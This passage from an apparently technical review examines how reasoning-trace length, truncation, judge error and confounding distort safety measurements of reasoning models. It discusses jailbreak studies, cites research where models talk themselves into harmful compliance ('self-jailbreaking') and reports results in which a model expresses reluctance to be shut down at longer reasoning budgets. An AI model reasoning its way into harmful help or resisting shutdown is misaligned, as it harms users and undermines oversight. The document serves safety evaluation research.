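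An evaluator can instead divide traces into windows of fixed length and measure, for each window, the share of previously clean traces in which harmful content first appears. This estimates the risk in the formula per window instead of per token, and shows whether it stays constant. In the hypothetical example below, an evaluator forces 1,000 traces to run for 2,000 tokens.

| Window (tokens) | Clean at start | First harm in this window | Rate for this window | Harmful so far |
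|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 501–1,000 | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 855 | 17 | 2.0% | 16.2% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 838 | 8 | 1.0% | 17.0% |

The rate per window shows that most of the risk is at the start and that a clean trace becomes less likely to turn harmful as it goes on. The cumulative figure in the last column still gets worse at every step, so someone who plotted only that column might report that longer reasoning makes the model less safe. The cumulative figure is the right one for a developer who plans to publish whole traces, but the window rate is more informative about how the model behaves as it reasons.

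If traces end on their own, later windows contain only the longer traces, which may be unusual. A simpler option is to pick one 500-token excerpt at random from each trace of at least that length and score only the excerpt. The judge then assesses the same amount of text at every budget, and the score can rise, fall or stay level. It's best to show the judge the surrounding text too, as Kakkar and colleagues did, but ask only about the excerpt.

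### Judges and long text

Traces are harder to judge than answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers built to detect unsafe text, on 5,000 sets of prompts, traces and answers. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines how much of the unsafe text a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. The average was 70.5 for answers and 66.3 for traces. The best classifier still flagged 16% of safe traces and missed 14% of unsafe ones. Llama-Guard-3-8B, the judge in the WildJailbreak comparison of Qwen3 models, scored 66 on answers and 63 on traces. (A majority vote of three language models supplied most of the correct labels, so these figures partly measure agreement between models.)

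Much of the problem probably comes from training. *ReasoningShield* (2025) points out that the usual moderation tools were trained on questions and answers, not reasoning traces. According to Kakkar and colleagues, some tools lose up to 20 F1 points on traces, because traces mix safe and unsafe passages and often mention harmful topics innocently.

Length by itself has no consistent effect on how accurately LLM judges evaluate a text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) grouped texts by length and found that the relationship between length and accuracy varied by dataset. On one dataset, all four judges were more accurate on moderately short texts than on the shortest or longest. On another, some were more accurate on longer texts. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for length.

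A judge may become more lenient as a trace gets longer. In the SAFECHAIN experiments, forcing R1-70B to keep thinking raised its share of safe responses on StrongReject by 32 points, although the judge scored the trace and the answer together. At temperature zero, the longer trace should begin with the same text as the default one, including any harmful content. If the judge had counted harm anywhere as unsafe, only responses with a clean trace and a harmful answer could have become safe, and it is unlikely that these made up a third of the total. More plausibly, the judge scored the text as a whole, so a long, cautious ending could outweigh a harmful beginning.

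### Checking the judge at every budget

Judge errors are most harmful when they differ between the conditions an evaluator wants to compare. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, gives a clear example. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, labelled 855 responses from agents without memory and 855 from agents with it, and a human annotator checked them all.

| | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
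|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) | 11.0 points |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) | 20.2 points |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | |
| Unsafe responses missed | 4 of 83 | 2 of 177 | |

Memory did make the agents less safe, but the measured effect was nearly doubled because the judge's false-alarm rate was almost four times as high in one condition as in the other. That rate could also differ between reasoning budgets, which could make safety appear to change with budget when it doesn't.

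With a sample of human labels at each budget, an evaluator can correct for this. If $s$ is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, $f$ is the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags, and $q$ is the share of all responses that it flags, then the true unsafe rate is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

For the agents with memory, $q = 0.336$, $s = 0.989$ and $f = 0.165$, which gives the human figure of 20.7%. Using the error rates from the agents without memory would give 32.0%, almost as wrong as making no correction. A developer who checks the judge only at the default budget and applies the result to every other budget could make the same mistake.

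The check needs enough labels to be useful. With 100 safe responses at each budget, a false-alarm rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so smaller differences will be hard to see. Labellers should not know the judge's verdict or the budget, though they may guess the budget from the length of the trace.

Human labels can also depend on length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of recognising a wrong answer if it was of medium length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Spotting a factual error is a different task from spotting harm, but an annotator who has to read 16,000 tokens of reasoning could easily miss a dangerous paragraph. Labelling excerpts of equal length from every budget would reduce this problem for both human annotators and the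 automated judge.

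## What cutting a response short does to the score

A small budget can interrupt a response before the model has refused or helped. This can happen in three ways:

- **No answer.** The trace reaches the cap, generation stops, and the model never starts its answer.
- **A forced answer.** The software ends the trace at a set length, as in budget forcing, and the model answers from the reasoning it has.
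- **A cut answer.** The model finishes its trace but reaches the cap partway through its answer.

If an evaluator scores all three like ordinary responses, the score can rise or fall with the generation budget even if the model would have made the same choices at every length.

### When no answer appears

A reasoning model can use its whole token budget on the trace. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on school maths problems with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens for the trace and answer together. Every response hit the cap, and the average answer was zero tokens long. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring software found the right number in some of the unfinished traces. A safety judge given an unfinished trace in place of an answer could make a similar mistake. It might label the trace as compliance if the model had begun to plan a harmful answer, or as a refusal if the model had noted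 the danger.

The problem can be concentrated in a single model or setting. In *ManagerBench* (2025), a safety test in which the model must choose option A or B, a Gemini model with bounded thinking gave neither option in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% for the other Gemini configuration. A very large token allowance does not remove the problem completely. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well 20 models simulate text-based environments, 86 of 32,640 responses used up their allowance of 65,536 tokens without producing anything usable.

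An empty response neither refuses nor helps, so its label depends on how the evaluator defines harmful compliance. If the definition is "did not refuse", the response counts as harmful, and the measured rate of harmful compliance will tend to be too high. If the definition is "gave harmful details", the response counts as safe, and the rate will tend to be too low.

Evaluators can give cut-off responses their own label instead of choosing between the existing ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which tests whether models admit that a question has no answer, uses the label "cognitive fixation" for any response that does not finish its reasoning within 10,000 tokens. That name implies the model was stuck, but some of those models might have finished at 11,000 tokens, so "unfinished" would be safer.

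### How a cap can create a trend

Suppose a model would help with 300 of 1,000 harmful prompts and refuse the other 700, however long it reasons. Its true harmful compliance rate is 30% at every budget. Refusals tend to be short, so 90% of them finish within a 1,000-token cap, but only 40% of the harmful answers do. With a 4,000-token cap, 99% of refusals and 95% of harmful answers finish.

| | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 4,000 |
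|---|---|---|
| Refusals that finish | 630 | 693 |
| Harmful answers that finish | 120 | 285 |
| Unfinished responses | 250 | 22 |
| **Harmful compliance, unfinished counted as safe** | 12.0% | 28.5% |
| **Harmful compliance, unfinished dropped** | 16.0% | 29.1% |
| **Harmful compliance, unfinished counted as harmful** | 37.0% | 30.7% |

Under the first scoring rule, harmful compliance more than doubles as the cap rises, so an evaluator might conclude that longer reasoning makes the model much less safe. The third rule gives the opposite impression. Both trends are artefacts, because the model's choices never changed.

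Dropping unfinished responses may seem neutral, but it leaves a sample with too many refusals. If $\pi$ is the true harmful compliance rate, $f_c$ is the share of harmful answers that finish and $f_r$ is the share of refusals that finish, then the rate among finished responses is

$$\frac{\pi f_c}{\pi f_c + (1-\pi) f_r}.$$

This equals $\pi$ only if harmful answers and refusals are equally likely to finish (or if $\pi$ is 0 or 1). Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, make the same point about accuracy on maths problems. Their example shows three responses from Qwen3-8B to one competition problem. The first is correct and ends after 1,478 tokens, the second is wrong and ends after 3,032, and the third is unfinished at a cap of 4,096. In this small sample, accuracy among finished responses is 100% at a cap of 2,000 tokens and 50% at a cap of 4,000.

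The paper treats correct, incorrect and unfinished as three separate states and estimates the probability of each at every budget. For a safety test, the states would be refused, helped and unfinished, with a fourth for safe compliance.

An evaluator can also give bounds. If $h$ of $n$ responses are finished and harmful, and $u$ are unfinished, then the share that would have been harmful without the cap lies between

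$$\frac{h}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{h+u}{n}.$$

In the example, the bounds are 12% and 37% at the smaller cap, and 28.5% and 30.7% at the larger one. The real change between the two caps could therefore be anything from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 18.7, so the results don't show even its direction. (These bounds cover only the missing outcomes. Sampling error comes on top.)

Using a hard cap to vary reasoning length has a more basic problem. Generation software usually doesn't include the cap in the model's input, so a response cut off at 1,000 tokens is just the first 1,000 tokens of a longer one. A curve made by changing only the cap therefore shows how many responses finish within the cap, but can't show whether more reasoning changes the model's answer. An evaluator who records where each response ends can also work out the score at every smaller cap from one run with a large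 cap.

The lower figure is still useful for a product that has a 1,000-token cap and hides its traces, because its users would receive complete harmful answers to 12% of these prompts. But it is a poor measure of the model's tendency to comply, and anyone able to raise the cap could get the harmful answers that were cut off.

### A false benefit of thinking

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a real case of this artefact. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In the first full run, with a budget of 1,024 tokens, the model recommended walking in 45% to 95% of responses with thinking on, depending on the system prompt. With thinking off, it was wrong 85% to 100% of the time, so thinking appeared to help.

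In 35 of the responses with thinking on, the model chose neither option, and Jo found that 31 of these had run out of tokens in the middle of the trace. The scoring had counted them as not wrong. When Jo repeated the thinking runs with 4,096 tokens, every response finished, and the model was again wrong 85% to 100% of the time. Jo caught the mistake only by reading the responses, and notes that a pipeline that used only totals would have reported the wrong conclusion. In a safety test, the same mistake would make thinking appear to reduce harmful compliance.

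The share of unfinished responses can also differ between the groups being compared. In one experiment in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), models received each question with one of four versions of reference material. At a limit of 1,536 tokens, between 35.7% and 50.0% of responses were empty, depending on the version. With 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, that range fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%. Harmful and harmless prompts could differ in the same way, so an evaluator should check both sets for unfinished responses before comparing refusal with over-refusal.

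### When the software forces an answer

Forcing the model to answer when its budget runs out gives the evaluator an answer to score for every prompt at every budget. But the score then measures how the model behaves when interrupted, and the method of interruption may affect the answer.

*CaseScope* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis from pathology images, limits reasoning to 4,096 tokens. If a model is still reasoning at that point, the software adds a closing sentence and an end-of-thinking marker, then allows up to 512 more tokens for the answer. The closing sentence, taken from Qwen3's thinking-budget feature, mentions limited time and continues "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". This wording is reasonable for a diagnosis, but in a safety test it would insert a commitment to give a solution into the model's reasoning just before the model decides whether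 to refuse, which could plausibly increase harmful compliance.

Inserting the end-of-thinking marker with no added sentence may also affect the score. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applies a simple classifier to a model's internal state at each token to estimate how likely the model is to refuse. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, this estimate dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning trace. Cutting the trace short and inserting the marker made the drop smaller and produced more refusals. Better-aligned models such as Phi showed little or no drop. Forcing an answer could therefore make some models look safer than they are when they finish reasoning on their own.

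As a control, the evaluator can measure the effect of the closing text by adding the same sentence to traces that ended by themselves and sampling new answers. If refusals change, the added sentence is responsible, because the reasoning before it is identical.

Turning thinking off also lets more responses reach an answer. *Same question, different history* (2026) did this for two models that often ran out of tokens before answering. Complete answers rose from about 23% to 95% for one model and from 80% to 99% for the other, which also received a larger token budget. This fix is sensible in a study of how models describe history, but it would remove the variable of interest in a study of reasoning length.

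### When the answer itself is cut

Evaluators met the third problem before reasoning models were common. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of getting models to comply with harmful requests. Earlier papers had allowed different numbers of tokens per response, and many scored responses by searching for stock refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. This is plausible because a phrase search counts a response as harmful if it ends before a refusal phrase appears.

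They fixed the response length at 512 tokens and trained a classifier to judge whether the response carried out the harmful request. The classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the refusal-based scoring of the older AdvBench test. More recent results also count against searching for refusal phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating harmful requests unchanged appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model evaluated the answers.

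The better judge makes the opposite error on cut answers. HarmBench's criteria exclude "vague or very short instances", so an answer that stops after one sentence of introduction counts as safe, even if detailed instructions would have followed. A cut can also remove a later change in the model's behaviour, such as when it refuses at first and then helps anyway.

A response that is cut short can still contain enough to score. In another of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B solved maths problems without a thinking trace. At a cap of 256 tokens, 40.8% of responses finished and 51.6% were correct, so at least 10.8% had given the right answer before the cap stopped them. Likewise, harmful instructions remain harmful whatever the model would have written next. An evaluator can count a cut response as harmful if it already contains enough detail, and otherwise as unfinished. This gives narrower bounds than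 treating every cut response as unknown.

HarmBench's fixed length can't be applied directly to reasoning models. GPT-oss-120b used an average of 599 reasoning tokens at high effort in the earlier test with scattered harmful requests, so a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer combined would often have left no room for an answer. The token allowance for the answer needs to stay fixed, separate from the budget for the reasoning trace.

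### Trace limits down to single digits

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, tested much shorter reasoning traces than most studies do. They took three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lowered the trace limit from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and then turned the trace off. On StrongReject, harmful compliance fell fairly steadily as the limit shrank. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only near zero.

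They also give harmful compliance rates for the two extremes, with thinking fully on and fully off:

| Model | StrongReject: on | StrongReject: off | WildJailbreak: on | WildJailbreak: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 70.9% | 3.1% | 79.6% | 24.8% |
| R1-8B | 32.3% | 3.6% | 71.1% | 27.0% |
| R1-14B | 53.7% | 0.5% | 66.8% | 14.5% |

In the length experiment, longer traces went with more harmful compliance. But the paragraph that presents the experiment begins by reporting a "positive correlation" between trace length and safety, so anyone who quotes only that first sentence will get the finding backwards.

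The difference between thinking on and thinking off is probably real, since the SAFECHAIN experiments showed a large one in the same family of models. The shape of the curve between those two settings is less certain. Chen and colleagues don't report how they enforced the limits, how many responses reached them, or how they scored unfinished text. They define attack success as a failure to refuse, which would count an unfinished response as harmful. But their main judge is prompted to label a response unsafe only if it gives specific harmful details, so it would probably label the same response safe. Under the judge's rule, missing answers alone could lower the rate of harmful compliance as the limit shrinks.

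The WildJailbreak results suggest that missing answers are not the whole explanation. A model could hardly give specific harmful help in 32 tokens, so harmful compliance should have been very low at that limit if it had covered the whole response. Perhaps the software ended each reasoning trace at the limit and let the model answer at normal length. Or perhaps Chen and colleagues requested the limit in the prompt and the models did not follow it, as often happens. In that case, the flat part of the curve would show only that the traces had stayed long. The actual trace lengths would show which explanation is correct.

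These results may also help explain why other studies find no effect. Wu and colleagues found a roughly flat refusal rate for Qwen3-8B, but their shortest trace was 100 tokens. The WildJailbreak curve is also nearly flat from 100 tokens upwards and is steep only below 32. If most of the change happens that early, a study that starts at 100 tokens will miss it. The StrongReject curve fits this explanation less well, because it already falls as the length drops from 1,024 to 100 tokens. The studies also used different models, prompts and judges, any of which could explain the difference in results.

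Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome settles early also points to the start of the trace, since the first fifth of a 500-token trace is only 100 tokens. When they drew 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, the majority outcome differed between the two on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. To find where in the trace such changes occur, an evaluator would need to test several trace lengths below 100 tokens, such as 0, 8, 32 and 64, all with the same closing text and the same allowance for the answer.

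### Checks to report

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), a test of whether models give unsafe medication advice, includes a good example of a truncation check. It allowed 2,000 tokens per response, and only four responses reached the limit, all of them among Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1,500. The share of Gemini's conversations that contained unsafe advice was still 97.2% without those four responses, and 97.4% without the four whole conversations. Leaving out the affected responses works as a check here because there are so few of them. At the smaller cap in the worked example, leaving them out would have given 16% instead of the true 30%.

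A budget curve should come with the following figures for each budget, separately for harmful and harmless prompts:

- **The share of responses that reached the cap**, divided into those that stopped in the trace and those that stopped in the answer.
- **The share of traces that the software ended**, with the exact closing text and the number of tokens allowed for the answer.
- **The share that finished, by outcome.** An unfinished response has no outcome yet, so this has to come from a run with a much larger cap. The evaluator counts how many of that run's refusals and harmful answers would have fitted within each smaller cap.
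- **Lower and upper bounds** on each safety rate.

A count of capped responses can miss some failures. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3-7B sometimes ended their output before closing the reasoning trace, even though they had tokens left. The evaluator should also check that each response has a closing marker and some text after it. A provider's filter can also stop a response. GlobeBench uses the provider's stop reason to separate filtered responses from those that ran out of tokens.

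The judge can also run out of tokens. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), reasoning models acting as safety judges returned empty strings when limited to 16 tokens, because they used all 16 on reasoning. With 500 tokens, they were nearly perfect. If the software treats an empty verdict as "safe", every harmful response that receives one passes. Longer traces may take more reasoning to assess, so the judge could fail more often as the tested model's budget grows. Counting invalid verdicts at each budget would reveal this.

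If the bounds are too wide, it is best to continue the unfinished responses from where they stopped, with a larger cap. Rerunning them at the same cap and keeping whichever attempt finishes would favour short responses, which in a safety test are disproportionately refusals.

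## Whether length causes the change or only accompanies it

Sorting responses by how long each trace happened to be can mislead an evaluator, even if every response finishes and the judge makes no mistakes. A model produces longer traces for some prompts than for others, and the prompts with longer traces may be ones it was more likely to comply with anyway. Longer traces will then come with more harmful compliance even if length has no effect.

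### How a trend can appear without an effect

Suppose a model helps with 5% of the clearly harmful requests in a test and 40% of the borderline ones, regardless of trace length. It usually refuses the clearly harmful requests quickly, so they account for 90% of the short traces but only 30% of the long ones.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Share from clear requests (5% compliance) | 90% | 30% |
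| Share from borderline requests (40% compliance) | 10% | 70% |
| **Harmful compliance** | 8.5% | 29.5% |

Harmful compliance more than triples even though length has no effect. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row might advise the developer to make the model think less, which would not prevent any harmful answers. Separating clear requests from borderline ones would show that the rate within each group doesn't change with length. But evaluators can't always tell in advance which requests will be borderline for a model, so comparing responses to the same prompt is safer.

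A model's decision to refuse or comply can determine how long it reasons. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 70 of 100 draws and stops reasoning after about 200 tokens, because a refusal needs no further planning. In the other 30 draws, it decides early on to help, then spends 1,500 tokens planning the answer. Every long trace ends in harmful compliance, but the extra length is a result of the decision to comply. Confusion could also produce a correlation between length and harmful behaviour, if a model that loses track of the problem both writes more and makes worse choices.

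How much a comparison can show about cause therefore depends on what it holds fixed and on who sets the length.

| Comparison | Same prompts at every length? | Same early reasoning? | Who sets the length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort all responses by length | No | No | The model |
| Sort each prompt's draws by length | Yes | No | The model |
| Request different amounts of reasoning | Yes | No | The evaluator, in part |
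| Cut or extend the same trace | Yes | Yes | The evaluator |

When the evaluator sets the length, a change in safety beyond sampling error must come from something the evaluator did. The cause could still be something like the wording of the request or the text that ends the trace, rather than the added or removed tokens.

### The longest traces at each level of effort

Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks on OpenAI's o1 models generally succeeded less often at higher levels of requested reasoning. But within every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of traces than on traces of median length.

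These results are compatible. Suppose that at medium effort, a typical trace has 500 tokens and attacks succeed 20% of the time, while the longest traces have 2,000 tokens and attacks succeed 30% of the time. At high effort, a typical trace has 2,000 tokens and attacks succeed 10% of the time. Compared with a typical medium-effort trace, a 2,000-token trace then goes with a higher attack success rate if the evaluator asked for medium effort, but a lower one if the evaluator asked for high effort. A plot that pooled all the traces by length would combine these opposite patterns and might show no trend.

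Zaremba and colleagues call the outliers "nerd sniping" and believe that the model gets trapped in unproductive loops of thought. They may be right, but the comparison can't show that the loops cause the failures. The longest traces may come from stronger attacks or harder tasks, in which case the attacks would have succeeded more often at any length. Comparing long and short traces for the same attack on the same task would rule this out, but confusion could still cause both the long trace and the failure.

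Whether length causes failures affects what a developer should do. An unusually long trace can be a warning sign either way, so a monitor could flag it for review. Stopping such traces early would prevent failures only if the extra reasoning caused them.

### Ranked lengths and requested lengths

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They measured length in two ways, and the difference between the results helps show how much selection matters.

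In the "natural" set-up, the researchers let the model choose its own length. They drew five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Each rank contains one response to every question, so hard questions are not overrepresented among the longest responses. In the "controlled" set-up, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using keywords such as "think harder" together with a token budget for Claude and the open models, and built-in effort levels for OpenAI's models. They then plotted the average accuracy at each requested budget against the average length.

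One of their tasks asks a trivial question, such as how many fruits there are if you have an apple and an orange, and surrounds it with irrelevant statistics. With five such distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the natural set-up fell from 70% on the shortest traces to 30% on the longest. The controlled set-up did not show this fall. If length itself had caused R1's errors, asking for longer traces should have caused more of them too. The more likely explanation is that R1 sometimes got distracted, and that distraction led to both longer traces and wrong answers. (The requested budgets had only a modest influence on the actual length, so the controlled test may not have produced traces long enough to show the effect.)

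Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the same task, by contrast, fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups. Confusion on particular draws is a poor explanation for the controlled result, because the average at each budget includes both confused and unconfused draws. Asking Opus 4 to think more made it less accurate, but the cause could be the extra reasoning or the wording of the request.

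Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety-related tasks, most of which showed weak or noisy trends. They concentrated on Survival Instinct because its trends were clear. One of its questions is how the model feels about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant, and the model can answer that it is okay with this or that it is not. In the controlled set-up, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

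With thinking off, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described reluctance to stop operating, while questioning whether the feeling was real or simulated. Part of the fall may therefore come from turning thinking on, not from thinking for longer. But when the budget rose from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, the model also shifted from practical arguments about usefulness to more emotional language.

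The figures are again averages at each requested budget, so the objection that confusion causes both length and error is weak here. A more serious problem is that Gema and colleagues chose the task because it showed clear trends. With 15 tasks and several models, a few combinations are likely to show a trend by chance, so the result for Sonnet 4 needs to be repeated with new questions.

The task also measures stated attitudes, not refusals. A model that says it would rather not be unplugged has neither declined a harmful request nor helped with one. The result is a reason to test safety at several lengths, but evaluators can't use it to predict whether refusal rates will rise or fall as length increases.

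### Predicting the outcome before the model thinks

If a model's answer is already settled when its reasoning trace begins, the trace's length can have little influence on it. To test how well the outcome can be predicted at that point, Ri and colleagues gave four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts and collected one response to each. Four safety classifiers voted on whether the final answer was a refusal. Ri and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict the vote from the state at the first token of the trace.

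They scored the probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen refusal as more likely to be a refusal than a randomly chosen compliant answer. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the trace scored close to chance, so the information was in the internal state and not in the word itself. That information became readable only near the end of the prompt, just before the trace began.

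Predicting a model's decision before it reasons doesn't by itself establish that the model has already decided. Suppose half the prompts are of a kind that the model refuses 95% of the time, and half are of a kind that it refuses 10% of the time. Suppose also that the model makes every decision at the very end of its trace. A probe that only distinguishes the two kinds of prompt would still predict refusal with an AUROC of 0.93, before the model had made its decision.

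The scores rose to between 0.90 and 0.97 when harmful and harmless prompts were pooled, which suggests that some of the probe's success comes from telling kinds of prompt apart. It would be more informative to test the probe on several outputs sampled from the same prompt, some ending in refusal and others in help. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt is the same for all of these outputs, so any difference must arise after the model begins to write.

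A predictable outcome may also be easy to change. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. On harmful prompts, an internal signal associated with refusal fell sharply at the first generated token in the distilled models but stayed strong in the chat models. To test whether this drop mattered, Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning trace to begin with one to eight tokens of safety-related text, such as "Safety" or "Let's think about safety first." The table shows harmful compliance on StrongReject and over-refusal on XSTest.

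| | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, no added text | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| Harmful compliance, one added token | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Harmful compliance, eight added tokens | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Over-refusal, no added text | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Over-refusal, eight added tokens | 38.0% | 22.4% |

A single token cut harmful compliance by more than half in both models, and an eight-token sentence did no better. Because the evaluator chose the token, this is evidence that the token caused the drop, and length can hardly be the reason. But over-refusal rose a great deal, at least with the eight-token sentence, so much of the drop probably comes from a general reluctance to answer.

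Ri and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they put the same sentence at the start of Olmo-3-7B-Think's traces. Harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. For GPT-OSS-20B, each rate changed by only about four points. So in some models, the opening of a trace can change an outcome that a probe would have predicted with fair confidence.

### Cutting a trace and sampling again

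Prefix resampling tests how much of the outcome is determined partway through a trace. The evaluator keeps the beginning of a trace, called the prefix, and samples several new endings. If all of the endings result in refusal, or none do, the prefix has determined the outcome. If only some do, the outcome depends on text generated after the prefix.

The earlier result that answers largely agree once a fifth of the trace is fixed came from this method. Ri and colleagues used eight traces per prompt, cut at intervals from 20% to 100% of their natural length, with eight answers at each cut. If $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals among the answers from trace $m$ cut at $B$, their measure of disagreement is

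$$\text{continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_m$ is the average over traces. Eight matching answers give 0, a split of seven to one gives 0.44, and an even split gives 1. If every answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875. All four models were already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and the figure fell further at later cuts. An average just under 0.2 could mean that four-fifths of the pieces gave unanimous answers and the rest behaved like coin tosses.

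Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking works more like completing a prefix than like deliberation. Their result supports this, but the support is weaker if the model had to answer immediately after the cut instead of resuming its thinking, and their description leaves open which it did. If it had to answer immediately, unanimity shows only that the model would give one kind of answer when interrupted at that point. All eight answers might be refusals at the 20% cut and compliant at the end of the full trace. The variance would be zero both times, although the outcome had reversed. Comparing the refusal rate at each cut with the rate for the same trace at full length would detect such reversals.

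The other problem is that low variance doesn't show whether the prefix or the prompt settled the outcome. For a single prompt with an average refusal rate of $\bar q$ across its traces, the variation in outcomes splits into two parts:

$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[q_m(1-q_m)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_m(q_m).$$

The left side is the variance when only the prompt is fixed. The first term on the right, the continuation variance, is what remains when the trace is fixed too, and the last term is the part that depends on which trace the model wrote. If all eight traces lead to refusal, every term is zero and the prompt alone determines the outcome. If four lead to refusal and four to help, the left side is 0.25, and all of it depends on the trace. The continuation variance is zero in both cases. A coin toss is therefore a lenient benchmark, because many prompts would produce near-unanimous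 answers without any shared reasoning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only contested prompts, on which the outcome depended on the trace. For 32 such prompts, they resampled the trace sentence by sentence. They started from the prompt alone, then from the prompt and the first sentence of the trace, then from the prompt and the first two sentences, and so on. From each point, the model wrote the rest of the trace and the answer ten times.

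In a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, disagreement dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. For one request about identity theft, the model helped in nearly all of 15 runs that began with one sentence and refused in all 15 that began with another, although the two sentences meant almost the same thing. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, disagreement declined gradually over the whole trace.

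This gradual decline may be consistent with the finding that outcomes are nearly settled at the 20% cut, even though GPT-OSS-20B was in both studies. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, most of which the model may treat the same way every time, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked only at contested ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome could be settled at the start of the trace for most requests and depend on later reasoning for a few. Results from the 32 prompts show where in the trace the outcome is decided when the trace matters, but they don't measure how often it matters.

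A budget curve would show the contrast between the two models. If one sentence determines whether the distilled Llama refuses, cutting its trace at 100 tokens or at 1,000 should give similar refusal rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same cuts could give different results on contested prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its function, but also note that the two models differ in size as well as training.

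### Sentences that argue for or against helping

A trace may swing between reasons to refuse and reasons to help. Ri and colleagues tested whether these swings affect the answer, using 500 prompts, half of them harmful. Three language models labelled each sentence in the traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one swing. Ri and colleagues cut the trace just before and just after each swing, and sampled 100 answers at each point.

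Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the stance in the text changed but the likely answer did not. Swings that did have a significant effect moved the answers toward the new stance 87% to 98% of the time.

This is stronger evidence about cause than the probe, because each comparison uses the same prompt and the same earlier reasoning, but it is worse at detecting small effects. When answers are evenly divided, the difference between two samples of 100 has a standard error of about seven points, so a real shift of ten points would usually count as no effect. A long trace could contain several such shifts that together might matter.

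*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) gives the content of the reasoning a larger role. It covers nine models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models they were built on gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 StrongReject prompts, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. For 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning trace contained at least one sentence in which the model talked itself into helping, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also correctly identified the request as harmful in its trace.

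When a model writes a sentence excusing a harmful request and then answers it, the model may have been going to help anyway, so the excuse may not have caused the answer. To test this, Yong and Bach stopped one model, s1.1-7B, at 102 such sentences and had it rewrite each one until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. They compared two scores calculated from the model's internal state, one for its tendency to comply and one for its estimate of how harmful the request was.

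| | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, with the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence, without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |
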